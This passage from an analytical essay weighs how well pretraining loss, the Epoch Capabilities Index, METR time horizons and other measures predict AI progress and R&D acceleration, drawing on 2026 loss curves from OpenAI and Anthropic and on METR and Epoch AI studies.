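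Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 $2,300. Opus cut training time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent, while two older models made no improvement distinguishable from random variation. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two leading models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve each 1 percent improvement for $1,000, Opus's horizon would be $120. The experiment also didn't test people working with AI, which is how companies mostly use it.

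Newer models may do better on both tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Companies can see whether their research as a whole is speeding up, but their evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts, but people were still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains.

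Both could be true. AI can help scientists design, train and debug new models without measurably changing the overall pace, and its contribution may have grown since October. The company's systematic assessment deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, since a chief executive has commercial reasons to present the lab's AI as powerful. But a company may also have reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report, where it could count as a danger sign.

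The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

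Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A simple extrapolation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it would compound with a fixed stock of chips depends on r and σ. Developers were still adding computing power when METR observed the faster pace, so although no bottleneck appeared then, one might if they stopped.

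A large increase in AI labor also doesn't mean an equal increase in research. OpenAI's research organization records 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, agents were still doing less work than people. But as AI takes over the easy tasks, researchers spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. If people still had to do a fifth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most five times as fast.

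Tadepalli therefore separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI labor, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When every kind of task is necessary, extra AI labor eventually helps very little unless that share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow research even after AI can do every task.

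Companies could test much of this directly by giving some research teams more AI agents while keeping their experiment compute the same. Whitfill and Wu hope to estimate σ with randomized trials. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to calculate their efficiency gains at a constant scale.

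## Which measure best predicts when AI passes humans?

Giving some research teams more AI agents would show how much AI speeds up research, but not when AI will pass people. To predict that, forecasters need something they can measure beforehand that changes with AI's ability. They also need a correct estimate of the value that corresponds to human performance.

Chess ratings were a good measure for predicting when programs would pass people. Both played the same game and were rated on roughly the same scale, so in the 1990s the ratings showed how far the best program was behind the world champion and how fast it was catching up. No such rating covers work in general. The number of connections in a brain and the amount of computing it does in a lifetime both give a human level to compare AI with. But AI outperformed experts at some work before it had as many connections as a brain, and it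 was still far behind an educated adult when it passed the brain's lifetime computing.

Pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon are more promising. AI companies used to keep their loss figures secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026, so forecasters can now compare the three measures over the same years.

### OpenAI's loss record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most AI techniques make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In November 2026 he published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The middle column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

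| Loss | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, still to come |

Even a rise from 40 to 47 percent makes a large difference over a long text, because the gains multiply from token to token. In a file of 1,000 tokens, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token removes 150 nats of surprisal, so the later model gives the whole file about 10⁶⁵ times as much probability.

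OpenAI matched the first three losses to abilities after it had seen the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The last row is a real prediction, but "transformative" is vague enough that people may disagree about whether it came true. None of the four losses is a human threshold. People's performance at guessing the next token would be a poor threshold, because nobody's job is to predict code token by token.

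### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

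The forecast depends heavily on the choice of line. A model with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.69 in about five months at the new rate, but would take more than three years at the old one.

Scaling laws predict the opposite of what happened, because they imply that loss should fall by less each year if effective compute grows at a steady rate. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and the best balance of parameters and text, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, which is the loss above the minimum that even an ideal predictor would have.

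The same law gives a rough estimate of how fast effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining must have grown. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table uses three invented values. The last column is an average over the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, with loss falling from 0.91 to 0.76.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth after | Average since GPT-4 |
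|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.2× | 5× | 1.5× |
| 0.50 | 1.4× | 16× | 2.0× |
| 0.65 | 1.6× | 240× | 3.7× |

Effective compute across the industry has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2020, so under all three assumed floors, OpenAI's pretraining progressed unusually slowly until early 2026. It then rapidly made up some of the difference under the two higher floors, but continued to progress more slowly than the industry under the lowest. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on web text, and a smaller exponent would raise all of these growth rates.

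In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from public statements and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining had used. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another big training run, since outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months. The commenter criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out.

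Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it was focusing on post-training a smaller model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming out almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

Part of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it switched to a tokenizer with about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a passage with a total surprisal of 900 nats has a loss of 0.90 per token when split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when split into 900. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch hid some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look bigger. But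 the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes that OpenAI's test set is small, as OpenAI says.

The test set also consists of code, and a developer can lower loss on code by putting more code in the training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from this kind of adjustment. He would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs.

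The catch-up explanation seems the best of these, and it implies that the 2026 rate won't last once OpenAI has caught up. But it may be incomplete, because Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and Anthropic had no long flat period to make up for.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in a reply to OpenAI. The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but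 not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss to limit AI development. The first, which also matters for forecasting, is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how large those gains can be.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
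|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 in ability.

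The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Nobody outside the company seems to know exactly how it differs from the original. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it includes more programming and more tasks in which models act as agents. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 instead of 149, a difference much too small to affect the argument.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can change the loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. That shift would also make loss a worse predictor, because more of each model's ability would come from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure.

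### When loss does predict ability

Loss looks like a much better predictor of ability in experiments that change one thing at a time. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 review of what researchers can learn from cheap training runs, reports that one group found predictable improvement in as few as 39 percent of tasks as models got bigger, while another found that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even when they differ in size, architecture and tokenizer, if they all trained on the same data.

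*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Test results from runs of every type and size fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. For hard tests, where small models score close to zero, the paper uses the probability the model gave to the right answer, which improves long before the model gets any answers right. This measure is useful for forecasting because it can reveal progress on a task that no model can yet do.

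Lower loss does not always predict better performance, even in controlled conditions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, the setting that shrinks parameters during training. In three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse on reasoning problems after further training than models with higher loss.

These results explain why a company can rely on loss while outsiders can't. When the data is held fixed and the model varies, lower loss usually means more ability. But companies change their data and the amount of reinforcement learning with every generation, so that relationship doesn't hold between GPT-4 and GPT-6, or between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

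### Why the capability indices didn't accelerate too

If loss is related to intelligence, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 should have shown up in other measures. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, four times as fast as the ECI has been rising. Two models are a weak basis for a conversion rate, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed any acceleration at the time.

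Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token, but a benchmark score also depends on how well the model uses many tokens in a row, for example to plan, check its work and start again. The researchers think the balance between these two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to o3, the ability to use many tokens improved greatly while prediction barely changed. In 2026 prediction improved quickly, so scores could have kept rising at the usual rate even if the ability to use many tokens was improving more slowly.

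The note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation requires one kind of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, which would be a convenient coincidence. Researchers could test it by making models answer immediately, without reasoning. If the explanation is right, scores on that test should have risen faster from early 2026. Alternatively, the benchmarks may be missing some of the improvement. Kinniment and colleagues had warned two weeks earlier that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

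### What raw compute would have missed

Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said after the curve came out that people tend to overestimate how much compute his company uses. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Those Claude models used at most 40 times as much compute as PaLM, which is growth of at most about 2.5 times a year. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected a much smaller difference in ability between PaLM and those models.

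Effective compute is meant to correct for this by also counting better methods. But outsiders can calculate it only by working backwards from a model's performance. If Claude does surprisingly well, they conclude that Anthropic's methods were efficient and raise their estimate of Claude's effective compute. Because they derived the estimate from Claude's performance, it is bound to fit. It predicts the next model's performance only if efficiency keeps rising at the same rate.

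### The ECI's steady climb

Any single benchmark stops being useful after a few years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on the MMLU exam in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the exam's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

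The ECI avoids this problem by linking easy tests to hard ones. Like many school exams, it uses item-response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a common version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is larger for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

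The index has a decent forecasting record. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. A line through those two scores would have predicted 172 by mid-September 2026. The best model at that time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, so the line reached that score about five months too early. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year gives 167, although that estimate used data from some models released after o3.

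A forecaster in early 2024 would have done much worse, because the best models without reasoning had been gaining only 6 points a year and nothing in the index showed that this was about to change. The date of the change is also uncertain, since Epoch AI found that the ECI began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

The trend also combines companies that accelerated at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) separates them and finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI led during the first period, and Anthropic had caught up by the second. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier, not from AI coding assistants, as many people believe.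 If so, neither speedup is evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

The ECI has no human threshold. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, so a score of 166 can't be translated into a share of human ability. People could take the same tests, but a chemist would do badly on the programming questions, so the human score would depend on whether AI has to beat one person or a team of specialists. A one-point gain may not represent the same improvement at 160 as at 130, so the index is better for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them.

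### Measuring in human time

The time horizon does use human units. METR collected 228 programming tasks and timed professional software engineers on them. It then fitted a curve for each model, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = α − β × log₂(human time)

A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes. Both sides of the equation are zero, which means a 50 percent chance of success, when log₂(human time) is 5, so the model's 50 percent time horizon is 32 minutes. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is only 6.5 minutes. GPT-4's actual 50 percent horizon is about 4 minutes.

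The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who measured the doubling time while models were improving from 2 to 30 minutes might have predicted the next few doublings too early.

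The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid timing for 29 percent of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this and for engineers who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. If the engineers METR timed were consistently faster or slower than usual, by as much as individual engineers differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the calculation.

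Time horizons are more useful for measuring how fast AI is improving than for predicting when it will reach a given level. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the estimated horizon shifts the date on which AI reaches a one-month horizon by about five months. A one-month horizon also might not mean that AI can do a month of an ordinary job, because horizons are measured on tasks with clear instructions and an automatic grader, which are easier to hand over to AI.

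METR's time-horizon chart also ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so forecasters can't check it against models released later that year.

### Which trend line predicted best?

Forecasting with a measure requires a way to extend it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

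The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from the results. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This test is much stricter than checking which curve fits best in hindsight, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

For the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

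Nobody could have used the winning curve, a pair of straight lines, before September 2024, because the second line describes progress after reasoning models appeared. The curve shows that progress was steady on each side of the break, which helps with forecasting only until another break occurs. Several accelerating curves also did almost as well as the pair of lines. A straight line and a hyperbola make similar predictions over six months but very different ones over five years.

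Epoch AI adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in other fields.

### A famous proof and some easy questions

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

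The gap between how much data AI and people learn from had not narrowed. A forecaster who expected people to keep their lead until AI could learn from as few words as a child does would have been badly wrong about this result. Sample efficiency matters little in a field where a model can generate as many attempts as needed and test which ones work.

A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it allows for rare successes on much longer tasks. AI's success on a task that no person had finished in 167 years therefore doesn't necessarily mean the measure failed. For the invented model above, with β at 0.6, the formula gives a 0.25 percent chance of success on a task about a thousand times as long as its horizon, which is ten doublings. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 92 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because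 a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the formula may not hold so far from the data. Still, the example shows why AI could pass people first on problems where a checker can discard the failures.

Most work has no such checker, so the failures matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. The average fell to 86 percent when models had to be correct every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question. An employee with a 97 percent chance of getting each such judgment right would get 50 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

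For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Fable 82 percent. The two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster who relied on it would not have expected this gap.

Tests of particular tasks can show directly when AI passes people, if they have a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, had a baseline from the start, but the scores at its launch in March 2026 did not indicate that a model would pass it by September. General measures such as the ECI give years of warning but don't show what will happen at the end of that period.

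The ECI has the best record of predicting the pace of progress a year or two ahead. The time horizon is more useful for software, where the time a task takes people is a meaningful measure, and loss is most useful to a company that can hold its data fixed. Someone forecasting when AI will take over a particular kind of work should use these trends to judge how fast models are improving, and test the models on samples of that work to see how far they are from being able to do it.

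| Measure | What it would have predicted | Where it failed | Human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Parity at about 100 trillion connections, perhaps by 2028 | AI beat experts at some work with far fewer | Yes, but AI didn't need to reach it |
| Lifetime compute | Parity in about 2022, at 10²⁴ FLOP | PaLM was far from matching an adult | Yes, but too low for the methods of 2022 |
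| Sample efficiency | People stay ahead until the data gap closes | New games and the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, but irrelevant where practice is unlimited |
| Effective compute | Fast, fairly steady progress | Outsiders must infer it from the abilities they want to predict | Only by borrowing one from the brain or another measure |
| Pretraining loss | Little progress from 2023 to 2025, then a leap in 2026 | Missed the gains from reasoning models | None |
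| ECI | A score of about 167 to 172 in September 2026, against 166 in fact | Missed the 2024 acceleration and Fable's lead over Astra at real work | None |
| Time horizon | Steady doubling in the length of software tasks | Equal steps are not equally hard, and the chart ends in May 2026 | In human units, but nobody knows what length equals a job |
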